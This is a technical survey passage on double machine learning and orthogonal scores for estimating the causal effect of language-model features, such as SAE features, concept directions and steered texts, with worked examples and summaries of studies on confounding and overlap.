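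$$\hat\theta - \theta = \frac{E[\Delta_m \Delta_\ell] - \theta\,E[\Delta_m^2]}{E[V^2] + E[\Delta_m^2]}.$$

Every term in the numerator is a product of two errors, so if both errors are small the bias is much smaller.

In the running example, where $Y = D + 0.5U$ and $X = U$, the true nuisances are $g = 0.5U$, $m = 0.6U$ and $\ell = 1.1U$. Suppose that every fit is too flat by a fraction $s$, so that with $s = 0.1$ the analyst uses $0.45U$, $0.54U$ and $0.99U$. This is a realistic mistake, because many machine learning methods penalise large coefficients. The plain estimate is then $1 + 0.3s$, and the orthogonal one is

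$$1 + \frac{0.3s^2}{0.64 + 0.36s^2}.$$

| Shrinkage of every fit | Plain estimate | Orthogonal estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03 | 1.005 |
| 20% | 1.06 | 1.018 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| 100% | 1.30 | 1.30 |

Increasing the error in the remainder from 10% to 20% doubles the plain estimate's error and roughly quadruples the orthogonal estimate's error, though that error starts much smaller. Most of the orthogonal estimate's advantage is gone by 50%. At 100%, the analyst subtracts nothing, so both methods reduce to the short regression.

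The model of the feature matters more than the model of the output. If the model of the feature is exact, $\Delta_m$ is zero and the bias vanishes, however bad the model of the output is. If the model of the output is exact but the analyst uses $m = 0$, the estimate is 0.64, as it was earlier when only the output was replaced by its residual. The doubly robust equation that Sani and colleagues use avoids this asymmetry. *DoubleML* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2023) describes DML software that offers both the doubly robust and the residual versions. The doubly robust version requires an estimate of $g$, though, and Mackey, Syrgkanis and Zadik (2018), in *Orthogonal Machine Learning*, point out that this can be awkward, since it typically means fitting a model in which $D$ must enter linearly. The residual version needs only two ordinary predictions, of $Y$ from $X$ and of $D$ from $X$.

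Errors in the fits also matter more when the denominator is small, which happens when $U$ predicts the feature well (poor overlap). Suppose that the variance of $V$ is 0.04 instead of 0.64, and that the fits are again 10% too flat. The plain estimate is then 1.075 and the orthogonal one is 1.069, so orthogonality barely helps. This is a serious concern for networks, where a detailed description of the remainder can nearly determine the feature.

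A Neyman orthogonal score also doesn't always give the most precise estimate. *On the Equivalence between Neyman Orthogonality and Pathwise Differentiability* (2026) shows that the residual-on-residual estimate generally has a larger variance than the best possible estimate, unless the noise $\varepsilon$ has the same variance everywhere.

Orthogonality also helps when researchers learn the target by stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train neural networks. *Stochastic Gradients under Nuisances* (Yu, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) proves that training converges to a neighbourhood of the right answer even if the nuisance estimate is wrong. The bound on the size of that neighbourhood grows with the fourth power of the nuisance error if the loss is Neyman orthogonal, and with the square if it is not.

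### Cross-fitting

An orthogonal estimate can still be biased if the analyst fits the nuisances and estimates the target on the same prompts. A flexible model partly memorises its training data, so its residuals on those data are too small. Suppose that in the running example the model of the feature removes 20% of each prompt's true residual and the model of the output removes 40%. The true residuals of $D$ and $Y$ are both $V$, so the analyst regresses $0.6V$ on $0.8V$ and gets 0.75 instead of 1. Ordinary linear regression avoids this problem because it applies the same linear projection to both variables.

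On prompts that a model has never seen, there is nothing to memorise. Cross-fitting uses this fact without wasting data:

1. Divide the prompts at random into $K$ groups, called folds.
2. For each fold, fit $\hat\ell$ and $\hat m$ on all the other folds.
3. Use these fits to predict $Y$ and $D$ in the fold that was left out, and subtract the predictions to get residuals $\tilde Y_i$ and $\tilde D_i$.
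4. Pool the residuals from all the folds and compute $\hat\theta = \sum_i \tilde D_i \tilde Y_i \big/ \sum_i \tilde D_i^2$.
5. Compute the standard error as for an ordinary regression of one residual on the other.

The last step is very useful in practice. If the nuisance estimates are accurate enough, the analyst can treat them as the true values when computing the standard error. With a score that is not orthogonal, the standard error would depend on the detailed behaviour of the machine learning method, which is often unknown.

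Bach and colleagues found that four or five folds worked better than two in a variety of examples. The folds also have to be independent, so Ahrens and colleagues keep all observations on one household in the same fold. For a language model, the equivalent would be to keep all tokens from one text together, along with all variants of one prompt.

The result depends somewhat on the random split. In a study of how hospital admission affects out-of-pocket medical spending, Ahrens and colleagues ran the procedure with five different splits and got estimates between 3,204 and 3,486 dollars for one group of patients, a range of about 30% of the standard error. They recommend repeating the procedure and reporting the median estimate, with a standard error that includes the variation between splits. Large variation may indicate poor overlap or unstable nuisance models.

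### What simulations show

Bach and colleagues illustrate the method on simulated data from a partially linear model with 500 observations, 20 control variables and a true effect of 0.5. A single run with two folds gave an estimate of 0.515 and a standard error of 0.045. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times, using random forests (averages of many decision trees) to estimate the nuisances. Estimates from a non-orthogonal score were clearly too high on average. The orthogonal score gave estimates that were too low without sample splitting, and combining it with cross-fitting removed the visible bias.

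Ahrens and colleagues report a more detailed comparison, based on data from 9,915 American households, of how much eligibility for a 401(k) retirement plan adds to a household's financial assets. They fitted models to the real data and used them to simulate new eligibility and assets, with a true average effect of about 6,889 dollars. Because the effect varies between households, the target is the average effect rather than the $\theta$ of a partially linear model.

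They compared three scores. Regression adjustment predicts each household's assets with and without eligibility and averages the difference. Inverse weighting compares eligible with ineligible households and gives more weight to those whose status was unlikely given their other characteristics. The orthogonal score starts from regression adjustment and adds an inverse-weighted average of its prediction errors. All three used the same random forest settings, and the results are averages over 10,000 simulated datasets.

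| Score | Cross-fitting | Average error (dollars) | 95% intervals that contain the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | Yes | 47 | 94.5% |
| Orthogonal | No | 142 | 91.1% |
| Regression adjustment | Yes | 595 | 83.4% |
| Regression adjustment | No | 644 | 81.5% |
| Inverse weighting | Yes | 756 | 85.1% |
| Inverse weighting | No | 747 | 85.3% |

The comparison favours the non-orthogonal scores because their intervals use the actual spread of the estimates across simulations, which a real analyst would not know. With the same advantage, the orthogonal score without cross-fitting would have reached 94.5% coverage, so its main problem was that its standard errors were too small.

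Cross-fitting made little difference to the non-orthogonal scores here, but it can be essential. In another of their simulations, the true effect was zero and the analyst had 200 candidate instruments, which are variables that affect the outcome only by changing the treatment. Only six of them affected the treatment. With an orthogonal score but no cross-fitting, a method based on boosted decision trees gave an average estimate of 0.37, and none of its 1,000 confidence intervals contained zero. With cross-fitting, the average was −0.02 and 95.9% of the intervals contained zero.

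These simulations use far fewer control variables than an activation has entries. Ahrens and colleagues warn that, in real applications, different reasonable choices of machine learning method can lead to qualitatively different conclusions. Cross-fitting provides one check without extra computation, because its residuals measure how well each method predicts held-out data.

### How accurate the nuisance estimates must be

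The sampling error of $\hat\theta$ shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of prompts. Bias from the nuisances is negligible if it shrinks faster than that. With an orthogonal score, the bias is a product of two errors, so each error only has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 prompts, $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01 and $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1. Ignoring constants, the nuisance errors can be up to about 0.1 with an orthogonal score but must be below 0.01 with the plain score.

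This requirement is modest for some problems. Ahrens and colleagues give the example of the lasso, which meets it if only a few control variables matter. But the guarantees for random forests and neural networks depend on special assumptions and tuning, and often don't cover the default settings. No known method meets the requirement if the nuisance is an arbitrary function of many variables.

The standard rates for smooth functions show how severe this problem could be for activations. For a function of $d$ inputs with $\beta$ bounded derivatives, the best achievable error shrinks like $n^{-\gamma/(2\gamma+1)}$, where $\gamma = \beta/d$. This is faster than $n^{-1/4}$ only if $\gamma$ is greater than 1/2. With two derivatives and three inputs, $\gamma$ is 2/3 and the error shrinks like $n^{-2/7}$, which is fast enough. With two derivatives and the 768 entries of a GPT-2 activation, the error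 shrinks like $n^{-1/386}$, so reducing it tenfold would take $10^{386}$ times as many prompts.

That is the worst case over all functions of this smoothness. *Optimally taming biases in black-box models for efficient semiparametric estimation* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) discusses functions built from simpler pieces, each with only a few inputs. A neural network can learn such a function at the rate set by the function's hardest piece, however many inputs there are in total. It is unclear whether the effect of a language model's remainder has this structure. If it doesn't, an analyst would have to summarise the remainder in a few variables and might leave out something that matters.

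### Orthogonality beyond the first order

If the nuisance estimates aren't accurate enough for a first-order guarantee, one might try to remove the second-order error too. Mackey and colleagues call a score $k$-th order orthogonal if all its derivatives with respect to the nuisance, up to order $k$, average to zero. The nuisance errors then only need to shrink faster than $n^{-1/(2k+2)}$. With $n = 10{,}000$ prompts, going from $k = 1$ to $k = 2$ raises the tolerable error from about 0.1 to about 0.22.

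Their construction is easiest to follow when the feature's residual $V$ has a known variance $\sigma^2$ at every value of $X$. The new score is

$$\big[Y - \ell(X) - \theta(D - m(X))\big]\,\big[(D - m(X))^2 - \sigma^2\big].$$

With estimated nuisances and the true $\theta$, the first bracket becomes $\varepsilon + \theta\Delta_m - \Delta_\ell$, and the second becomes $V^2 - \sigma^2 - 2V\Delta_m + \Delta_m^2$. At each value of $X$, everything in the second bracket except $\Delta_m^2$ averages to zero. The average score is therefore $E[(\theta\Delta_m - \Delta_\ell)\Delta_m^2]$, the average of a product of three errors.

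A score is useful only if its average also changes with $\theta$. This score's average changes at the rate $-E[V^3]$, which is zero if the feature's residual is symmetric. The analyst can then use a cubic version, as long as $E[V^4]$ differs from $3\sigma^4$. Both versions fail for a normal distribution, which has $E[V^3] = 0$ and $E[V^4] = 3\sigma^4$. Mackey and colleagues prove that if the residual is normally distributed, the average of every second-order orthogonal score stops depending on $\theta$, and that if it is not, a usable score exists.

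They tested the method on simulated sales data, where the treatment was a price with occasional random discounts, so the residual was far from normally distributed. The data had 5,000 observations and 1,000 control variables, 100 of which mattered, and the true effect was 3. The first-order estimates were centred on 2.78 with a standard deviation of 0.022, which put their centre ten standard deviations below the true effect. The second-order estimates were centred on 3.0, with a larger standard deviation of 0.032.

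SAE features seem well suited to this method because they are inactive on most prompts and strong on a few, which tends to skew their residuals. But their variance also changes a lot with context, so the analyst would have to estimate $\sigma^2$ as a function of $X$, which adds another nuisance function.

Mackey and colleagues left open whether a different method could do better in the normal case. Jin, Mackey and Syrgkanis (2025), in *It's Hard to Be Normal*, prove that no method using only the data and black-box estimates of the nuisances can. In the worst case, DML's error already shrinks about as fast as possible, even if the variance of the residual is known exactly. The best possible error in this case also has $\sigma^2$ in the denominator, so poor overlap increases it for any estimator. DML is similarly unbeatable when the treatment is binary, so an analyst who records a feature only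 as active or inactive gives up a possible improvement. For residuals that are independent of $X$ and not normal, Jin and colleagues construct estimators that can achieve higher orders of robustness than DML.

Bonhomme, Jochmans and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Neyman Orthogonality in Moment-Condition Models*, avoid the obstacle by restricting the nuisance to a finite list of numbers instead of allowing an unrestricted function. Their scores also combine several independent observations. Estimating a squared mean shows why this helps. On average, squaring the mean of ten independent readings overestimates it by a tenth of the readings' variance, but multiplying two separate readings gives the right answer. Even in restricted models, some targets have no score that is completely insensitive to the nuisance, according to *Orthogonal Moments in Likelihood Models* (2026).

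### Is a product of errors the best one can do?

The bound for DML does not distinguish misspecification in the nuisance models from sampling error. Gu and colleagues asked whether separating the two could produce a better estimator.

They study the case where the analyst cannot learn how the feature depends on the remainder. The error in $\hat m$ then never becomes small, and the product of the two errors is only about as small as the error in $\hat g$. Writing $\delta_{\text{mis}}$ and $\delta_{\text{samp}}$ for the misspecification and sampling error in the model of $g$, the error bounds are, up to constants,

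$$\text{DML: } n^{-1/2} + \delta_{\text{mis}} + \delta_{\text{samp}}, \qquad \text{new estimator: } n^{-1/2} + \delta_{\text{mis}} + \delta_{\text{samp}}^2.$$

If both errors are 0.1, their contribution falls from 0.2 to 0.11. Gu and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no estimator can improve on the second bound in this case. The product form is therefore not the best attainable when $m$ cannot be learned.

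The new estimator never tries to learn $m$. After fitting $\hat g$ on half of the data, it gives each data point in the other half a weight $a_i$ and computes

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i\,\big(Y_i - \hat g(X_i)\big).$$

It chooses the weights so that the average of $a_i D_i$ is exactly 1 and the average of $a_i f(X_i)$ is close to zero whenever $f$ is the difference between two functions that the model of $g$ can represent. Substituting $Y_i = \theta D_i + g(X_i) + \varepsilon_i$ shows that, apart from noise, the error in $\hat\theta$ is the weighted average of $g - \hat g$. Let $g^*$ be the model's best approximation to $g$. The weights cancel most of the sampling error, $g^* - \hat g$, because it is a difference between two functions that the model can represent, but they do nothing to remove the misspecification, $g - g^*$, which is not such a difference.

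In a simulation with 1,024 data points in each half, Gu and colleagues made $m$ progressively harder to learn. The error of DML grew, while the error of the new estimator hardly changed. In the same simulation, the neural network that estimated $g$ was most accurate after about 40 passes through the data, but the estimate of $\theta$ was best after about 100, when the network was already overfitting. Longer training reduces misspecification but increases sampling error, so it improves the estimate of $\theta$ if the weights remove most of the sampling error.

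### A remainder that was left out

The results above all require $X$ to contain everything related to both the feature and the output. DML tolerates imprecise estimates of a remainder that the analyst has recorded, but it does not correct for one left out of $X$.

Suppose that the output in the running example is really $Y = D + 0.5U + 0.4W$, where $W$ is a part of the network that nobody recorded. Let $W$ have variance 1, no correlation with $U$, and a covariance of 0.32 with $D$. Even if the analyst knows $m$ and $\ell$ exactly, the residual-on-residual regression gives

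$$1 + 0.4 \times \frac{0.32}{0.64} = 1.2.$$

With 10,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.19 to 1.21, which excludes the true value of 1. More prompts would only narrow the interval around 1.2. Checking the predictions on held-out prompts would not reveal the problem, because both nuisance functions are already the best possible predictions from $U$.

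## Orthogonal estimates from a network's activations

Economists can rarely go back and measure a variable that nobody recorded, like $W$, but researchers who run a network can save every activation at a layer for every prompt. If they used all of these activations as the control $X$, the analysis would include everything at that layer, but it would leave nothing to estimate.

### Controlling for the whole activation

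An SAE or a probe computes a feature's strength $D$ from the activation $h$, so controlling for all of $h$ leaves no variation in $D$. More prompts don't help, because $D$ is a function of $h$ by definition.

Controlling for only part of the remainder brings back omitted-variable bias. In the running example, $Y = D + 0.5U$, and $D$ and $U$ have a correlation of 0.6. Suppose $U$ is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance and equal correlation with $D$, and the researcher's summary of the remainder captures only one of them.

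| Control | Variance left in $D$ | Estimated effect (truth: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1.30 |
| Half of $U$ | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| All of $U$ | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| The whole activation | 0 | Undefined |

The third row is the goal, but a researcher who doesn't know what $U$ is cannot tell when they have reached it.

An obvious compromise is to control for everything except the feature's own direction. The controls then no longer contain $D$ itself, but they may still predict it very well, because networks often spread information over many directions. Suppose that $D$ has variance 1 and that each of the other 767 coordinates of a GPT-2 activation equals $D$ plus independent noise of variance 9. Each coordinate has a correlation of only 0.32 with the feature, but together they leave

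$$\frac{1}{1 + 767/9} \approx 0.012$$

of its variance. The standard error of the effect is then about nine times as large as it would be if $D$ kept all its variance, and errors in the nuisance models do more damage too. In a real network the noise is correlated across coordinates, which could make the loss smaller or larger.

### Sood's concept coordinate

In *One Concept at a Time*, Sood (2025) proposes a way to separate a feature from its controls. The method is for social scientists who want to know, for example, whether a respectful tone makes voters respond better to a campaign's text messages, apart from any effect of the messages' length or topic. It uses a language model to measure the messages, turning each one into an activation $h$.

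The researcher first collects minimal edit pairs, which are two versions of a text that differ as little as possible except in the concept, such as a curt and a respectful version of the same message. Subtracting the activation of one version from that of the other gives one difference vector per pair. A principal component analysis then finds the few directions, usually between one and ten, that account for most of these differences. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $Q$, every activation splits into

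$$h = Qz + r, \qquad z = Q^\top h,$$

where $z$ is the concept coordinate and $r$ is the residual, which is perpendicular to the concept directions.

Before estimating anything, the researcher runs tests that can reject the concept:

- **Concentration:** whether a few directions account for most of the differences between paired texts.
- **Stability:** whether two random halves of the pairs, or pairs from different contexts, give similar directions.
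- **Alignment:** whether texts with a higher $z$ also get higher ratings for the concept, from people or from another model.
- **Entanglement:** whether $z$ also follows length, sentiment, topic or some other concept.

The analysis can go ahead if all four results are good, but is only exploratory if they are middling. If the directions are unstable, too numerous or poorly aligned, the researcher should conclude that this model has no clean direction for the concept and should not claim to have isolated it. Sood gives no numerical cut-offs, so two researchers could reach different conclusions from the same results.

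A concept that passes becomes the feature in a partially linear model,

$$Y = \theta z + g(X, r) + \varepsilon,$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, such as whether the voter replied, and $X$ now stands for other recorded facts about the case. The researcher estimates $\theta$ with cross-fitting and a regression of residuals on residuals. Sood's equations contain a slip here, because they subtract $g$ from the outcome when they should subtract the average outcome given the controls. With $g$, the score is no longer orthogonal to errors in the model of the feature. In the running example, a model of the feature that is 10% too flat would give 1.05 even if $g$ were exactly right, compared with 0.994 for the correct version. An analyst who simply trains a model to predict the outcome from the controls will get the right function anyway.

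The estimate describes how the outcome changes when $z$ rises and $r$ stays the same. It applies to one model, one choice of layers and one set of edit pairs, and Sood says explicitly that it is not the effect of respect in general. Its meaning also depends on how $r$ relates to $z$. If a respectful tone makes messages longer, and $r$ records length, the estimate leaves out any effect respect has through length. If something unrecorded influences both $z$ and $r$, controlling for $r$ can introduce a bias.

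The edit pairs matter more than any later step. Suppose $D$ and $U$ have perpendicular directions, and every edit that adds one unit of $D$ also adds 0.3 units of $U$. The learned direction then mixes the two, and the estimated effect is 1.15 per unit of $D$. Controlling for $r$ cannot correct this, because $r$ leaves out everything along the learned direction, including the unwanted part. The entanglement test might reveal the problem, but only if the researcher measured $U$.

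The perpendicular split avoids an exact failure of overlap because $r$ does not contain $z$. But $r$ can still predict $z$, as the 767 coordinates did above, so Sood has to assume that $z$ still varies at each value of the controls. The paper includes no real or simulated data. Nobody has yet shown how many concepts would pass the tests, or how much $z$ would still vary for those that do.

### Steered texts and residualised controls

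Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) did run experiments in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. They also study how a feature of a text affects its readers, but they generate the texts by steering a language model.

The researchers begin with labelled texts, such as public comments from Californian council meetings rated civil or uncivil, and search for SAE features that separate the two labels. They choose features from the best candidates by hand, using published descriptions. A language model then writes a reply to each text while the researchers add a multiple of one feature's direction to the model's activations, leaving the SAE's reconstruction error in place.

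One of their examples steers a feature for insults while the model replies to a resident who wants the council to ban leaf blowers. With no steering, the reply thanks the resident and supports the ban. With moderate steering, it stays polite but raises concerns about businesses that need leaf blowers. With strong steering, it mocks the resident's "failed attempts at relevance". The steering changes the reply's position on the ban as well as its tone, and readers might react to either.

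To handle such side effects, Feldman and colleagues measure how strongly each reply expresses the feature by averaging the alignment between the activations and the feature's direction. The treatment $T$ is 1 for the top fifth of replies and 0 for the bottom fifth, and they drop the rest. They also drop any original text without replies in both groups, and weight the remaining replies so that each original text counts equally in the two groups. This prevents differences between the original texts from biasing the comparison. If steering had no side effects, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes would correctly estimate the feature's effect.

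To control for side effects, they use an embedding of each reply, a vector that a separate, smaller model computes to summarise the text. An embedding rich enough to record the reply's position on leaf blowers also records how insulting it is. The probability of treatment given the embedding is then always 0 or 1, so overlap fails. In their experiments, raw embeddings predicted the treatment almost perfectly.

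To address this, they remove information about the treatment from the controls. In the main version, they predict each coordinate of the embedding from $T$ and keep the residual. Since $T$ has only two values, this amounts to subtracting each group's average embedding. The other version drops the embeddings' first principal component, which held most of the information about the treatment. They then estimate the treatment effect with a cross-fitted residual-on-residual method that lets the effect vary from text to text.

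They also prove a bound on the error. Let $\tilde X$ be the reduced controls and $X^\perp$ everything about the text, apart from the treatment, that affects the outcome. The bound requires three assumptions:

1. Both treated and untreated texts occur at every value of $\tilde X$.
2. Among texts with the same $\tilde X$, the distributions of $X^\perp$ in the two groups are at most $\delta$ apart. The distance here is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the texts of one group to make it match the other.
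3. Moving $X^\perp$ by one unit changes the expected outcome by at most $L$.

The paper states that the bias is then at most $2L\delta$, but the proof in its appendix establishes a tighter bound of $L\delta$. Let $p$ be the share of texts at a given value of $\tilde X$ that are treated. The treated texts stand in for all texts at that value, and only the untreated share, $1-p$, can differ from them, so the error is at most $(1-p)L\delta$. The same argument for the untreated texts gives an error of at most $pL\delta$, and the two bounds add up to $L\delta$.

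Researchers cannot calculate $\delta$ or $L$ from the data because $X^\perp$ is unobserved. A small example suggests that $\delta$ may often be large. Suppose that half of the texts are treated, that $U$ is 0.6 higher on average in treated texts but otherwise has the same distribution, and that $Y = T + 0.5U$. The true effect is 1. Subtracting each group's average from $U$ gives a control with the same distribution in both groups, so overlap is perfect. But a treated and an untreated text with the same value of this control still differ by 0.6 in $U$, so their outcomes differ by $1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.3$, the same estimate as with no control. The error of 0.3 equals the bound, $L\delta = 0.5 \times 0.6$.

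The method restores overlap by removing whatever the controls share with the treatment, but that shared part also contains the confounding. In the leaf blower example, the controls would lose the average shift in the replies' position on the ban, so the estimate would attribute the effect of that shift to the insults. Removing the shared part is harmless only if it reflects nothing but the treatment, and researchers cannot tell whether it does from the embeddings alone. The reduced controls can still account for side effects that leave a property's average unchanged, and researchers can use them to see how the effect varies between texts.

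The experiments used 300 texts from each of three datasets, three language models and 81 combinations of dataset, model and feature, with 607,500 generated texts in total. Feldman and colleagues simulated the outcomes, with a true average effect of 5. The table gives the average size of the error in the estimates of that effect.

| Language model | Raw embeddings | Group averages subtracted | First component dropped |
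|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |

Controlling for the raw embedding gave errors of around 80% of the true effect. The reduced controls lowered this to between 20% and 32%, which is still large.

These results are weak evidence that the method removes confounding, because Feldman and colleagues built the simulated outcomes from the residualised embeddings. Nothing the method discards could affect those outcomes, so the kind of bias in the example above could not occur in the simulation. When the outcome depends linearly on these embeddings, even a plain difference between group averages should be close to the truth, but the paper compares only raw and reduced controls.

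The table also leaves out features that responded poorly to steering or made the text incoherent. For these features in Qwen, subtracting group averages gave an average error of 379, compared with 1.78 for raw embeddings and 0.80 for dropping the first component.

### Erasing a feature from the controls

Interpretability researchers have a general version of this operation, called linear concept erasure. It edits activations so that they no longer have any linear relationship with a concept. The best-known method is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). For a concept measured by one number, let $x$ be an activation with the average subtracted, $c$ the vector of covariances between its coordinates and the concept, and $w$ the weights of the best linear predictor of the concept. LEACE replaces $x$ with

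$$x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot c}\,c.$$

After this edit, every coordinate has zero covariance with the concept. As Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) explain in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, no other linear edit with this property, even one that also adds a constant, changes the activations less on average. The edit also works on new text without concept labels, because its formula needs only $x$.

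Erasure is a form of residualisation, but in the opposite direction from the one that corrects omitted-variable bias. The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem and double machine learning remove the remainder from the feature, which gives $D - 0.6U$ in the running example and a slope of 1. Erasure removes the feature from the remainder, which gives $U - 0.6D$. Since

$$Y = D + 0.5U = 1.3D + 0.5\,(U - 0.6D),$$

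a regression on $D$ and the erased control has a slope of 1.3 on $D$. A researcher who erases a feature from the activations and then uses them as controls gets the full omitted-variable bias, for the same reason that post-hoc orthogonalisation did.

A study of chemistry models suggests that linear erasure may not restore overlap either. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) examined ten neural networks that predict molecular properties. These properties depend on a molecule's composition (which atoms it contains) and its geometry (how they are arranged), and the two are correlated. To isolate the geometry, Steier regressed the activations on the composition and kept the residuals.

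As a test, Steier tried to predict the average mass of a molecule's atoms from these residuals. That average depends only on composition, so the residuals should not predict it if the regression had removed all information about composition. A linear model explained none of the variance, but gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and can fit nonlinear relationships, explained between 68% and 95% of it. The regression had therefore removed only the information about composition that a linear model could use.

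Steier concludes that researchers should use linear probes on residuals of this kind. The result may be a problem for effect estimation, because double machine learning often uses such flexible methods for its nuisance models. If these methods can recover the feature from the erased controls, the variation in the feature disappears again.

Steier's main results concern what a linear probe can read from the activations, not what the network does with it. The probe predicted the HOMO-LUMO gap, an energy difference that affects how a molecule reacts and absorbs light. The residuals explained between 8% and 53% of the gap's total variance, depending on the network, and composition alone explained 39%. Regressing composition out of the gap as well, as in the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, gives the partial $R^2$, the share of the remaining variance that the residuals explain. For the network ViSNet,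 the figure rises from 51% to 83%, roughly 0.51 divided by $1 - 0.39$. The lowest-ranked network reaches only 17%. The ranking stays the same except that two adjacent networks swap places.

The most convincing check compares isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. Because isomers have the same composition, no trace of composition left in the residuals, linear or not, can distinguish them. A linear classifier using the residuals of the best network, PaiNN, picked the isomer with the larger gap 94.6% of the time. Prompts matched on a suspected confounder could serve the same purpose in a language model.

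### Adding known confounders to a network

Pfeuffer and colleagues study the problem from the other side. Their target is what a network learns from an image, such as a brain scan, and the nuisance is a known confounder, such as the patient's age. They assume that the outcome is the sum of an image effect $f$, an age effect $q$ and noise. A network that receives only the image learns

$$f(\text{image}) + E[\,q(\text{age}) \mid \text{image}\,].$$

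The second term is the part of the age effect that the network can predict from the image. This extends the omitted-variable formula to effects of any shape. If $f$ is $D$, $q$ is $0.5U$, and both $D$ and $U$ are normally distributed, the network learns $D + 0.3D = 1.3D$.

Many corrections try to make a trained network's predictions uncorrelated with the confounder. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that this usually leaves some of the bias. Regressing $U$ out of the prediction $1.3D$ gives $1.3(D - 0.6U)$, which has no correlation with $U$ but is still 30% too large. Even if the size were right, the result would describe only the part of the image effect that is unrelated to age. Age-related changes in the brain may affect the risk of disease, so a doctor might not want to discard them.

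Their own method trains the network on one part of the data, then refits only its last layer on another part, with age as an extra input. Swapping the parts and averaging the resulting models is a form of cross-fitting. They also show how the method depends on overlap. Let $\rho$ be the highest correlation that any function of the image can have with any function of the confounder. The squared error in the estimated image effect can be up to $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the squared error in the predicted outcome, not counting noise. That factor is about 1.6 when $\rho$ is 0.6 and about 25 when it is 0.98. When $\rho$ is 1, as when the image reveals age exactly, the bound no longer applies.

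They tested the method by predicting high alcohol consumption from brain scans in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They resampled the training data to create a strong artificial link between drinking and age that was absent from the test data. The score is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen heavy drinker above a randomly chosen person who does not drink heavily.

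| Training and correction | AUC |
|---|---|
| No artificial link with age in the training data | 0.702 |
| Artificial link, no correction | 0.614 |
| Artificial link, LEACE | 0.642 |
| Artificial link, age as a control, same data for both steps | 0.635 |
| Artificial link, age as a control, three-fold cross-fitting | 0.686 |

Adding age as a control recovered most of the lost accuracy, but only when the two training steps used different data. A single split gave an AUC of 0.666, and cross-fitting raised it. The test measures prediction because nobody knows the true effect of a real brain scan. In simulated images with a known effect, the method's error shrank towards zero as the amount of data grew.

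Two of their simulations are discouraging for using SAE features as controls. When the confounder was measured with error, some of the bias remained no matter how much data they used, and SAE feature activations almost certainly contain measurement error too. When the confounder's effect was nonlinear but the model treated it as linear, more data made the bias worse, because the network got better at learning from the image the part of the effect that the model hadn't controlled for.

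### SAE features as controls

In *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) directly tested SAE features as controls. They considered studies in which a text's content affects both a treatment and an outcome. For example, an article's topic may influence both the device people read it on and whether they share it. Controlling for a rich summary of the text can violate overlap, while a poor summary may miss the confounder. They hoped SAE features would be a good compromise, because only a few are active on any one text.

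They trained an SAE with 128 features, 32 of them active at a time, on text embeddings. They then selected the features that predict the treatment, adding more until a statistical test indicated that the rest contributed nothing. This procedure can also show that an SAE is too small. When the SAE had only 32 features and the confounder was more complicated, the procedure selected nearly all the features, which suggests that the SAE had mixed several topics.

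In one experiment, the confounder was the topic of a newsgroup post: computers, religion or something else. The experiment simulated the treatment and the outcome, with a true effect of 2, and hid the topic labels from the estimators. It compared double machine learning with matching, which compares treated and untreated posts whose features fall into the same coarse bins and discards posts with no match. The results are averages over 100 simulations.

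| Controls and method | Bias | Intervals that contain the truth | Treated posts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0% | All |
| Embeddings, double machine learning | 0.191 | 0% | All |
| SAE features, double machine learning | 0.054 | 0% | All |
| SAE features, matching | 0.021 | 95% | 0.3% |
| Selected SAE features, matching | 0.027 | 77% | 4.8% |

Controlling for the embeddings was worse than controlling for nothing. *Adjustment for confounding using pretrained representations* (Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler, 2025) is the source of the embedding method and sets out conditions for such controls to be valid. Missing information cannot explain why the embeddings did worse than the SAE features, because the SAE computes its features from the same embeddings. Zhong and colleagues used simple linear and logistic regressions as nuisance models, and suspect these learn more easily from sparse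 features. More careful nuisance models might remove the difference.

With SAE features, double machine learning removed about two thirds of the bias. The remaining error was under 3% of the true effect, but the confidence intervals were so narrow that none contained it. An orthogonal score gives a reliable standard error only if the nuisance models are accurate enough, and these were not.

Matching gave valid intervals by discarding all but 0.3% of the treated posts, which left at most about 55 from a dataset of 18,331 posts. This did no harm in the simulation because the effect was the same for every post. If the effect varied, the estimate would describe only the few posts that had a match. The loss of overlap is easy to see with matching but not with double machine learning, which uses all the posts.

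In a harder experiment, each EU law could have several of five topic labels. Double machine learning with SAE features reduced the bias only from 0.286 to 0.132. Matching reduced it to 0.034 but used just 0.25% of the treated texts. In both experiments the hidden confounder was a set of topics, which is probably the kind of information SAE features represent best.

### Effects on the network's own output

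All of these studies concern outcomes outside the network, such as voters' responses, readers' judgments, drinking habits or simulated variables. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have used an orthogonal method to estimate an internal feature's effect on the network's own output and checked the estimate against a known true value.

Some related work applies double machine learning to language models, but with treatments outside the network. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the prompt as the treatment. *CausalMix* (2026) uses the mixture of training data as the treatment and the trained model's performance as the outcome.

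Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, make SAE features the outcome instead. They look for features that respond to the treatment in a randomised scientific trial, such as one that films ants after exposing them to a substance. They prove that as a trial grows, every feature that picks up a trace of the true effect becomes statistically significant, however strict the correction for multiple tests. To correct this, they find the feature with the largest effect, hold it fixed, and test the others again. Here too, a small leak between features produces false findings unless the analysis controls for the right feature.

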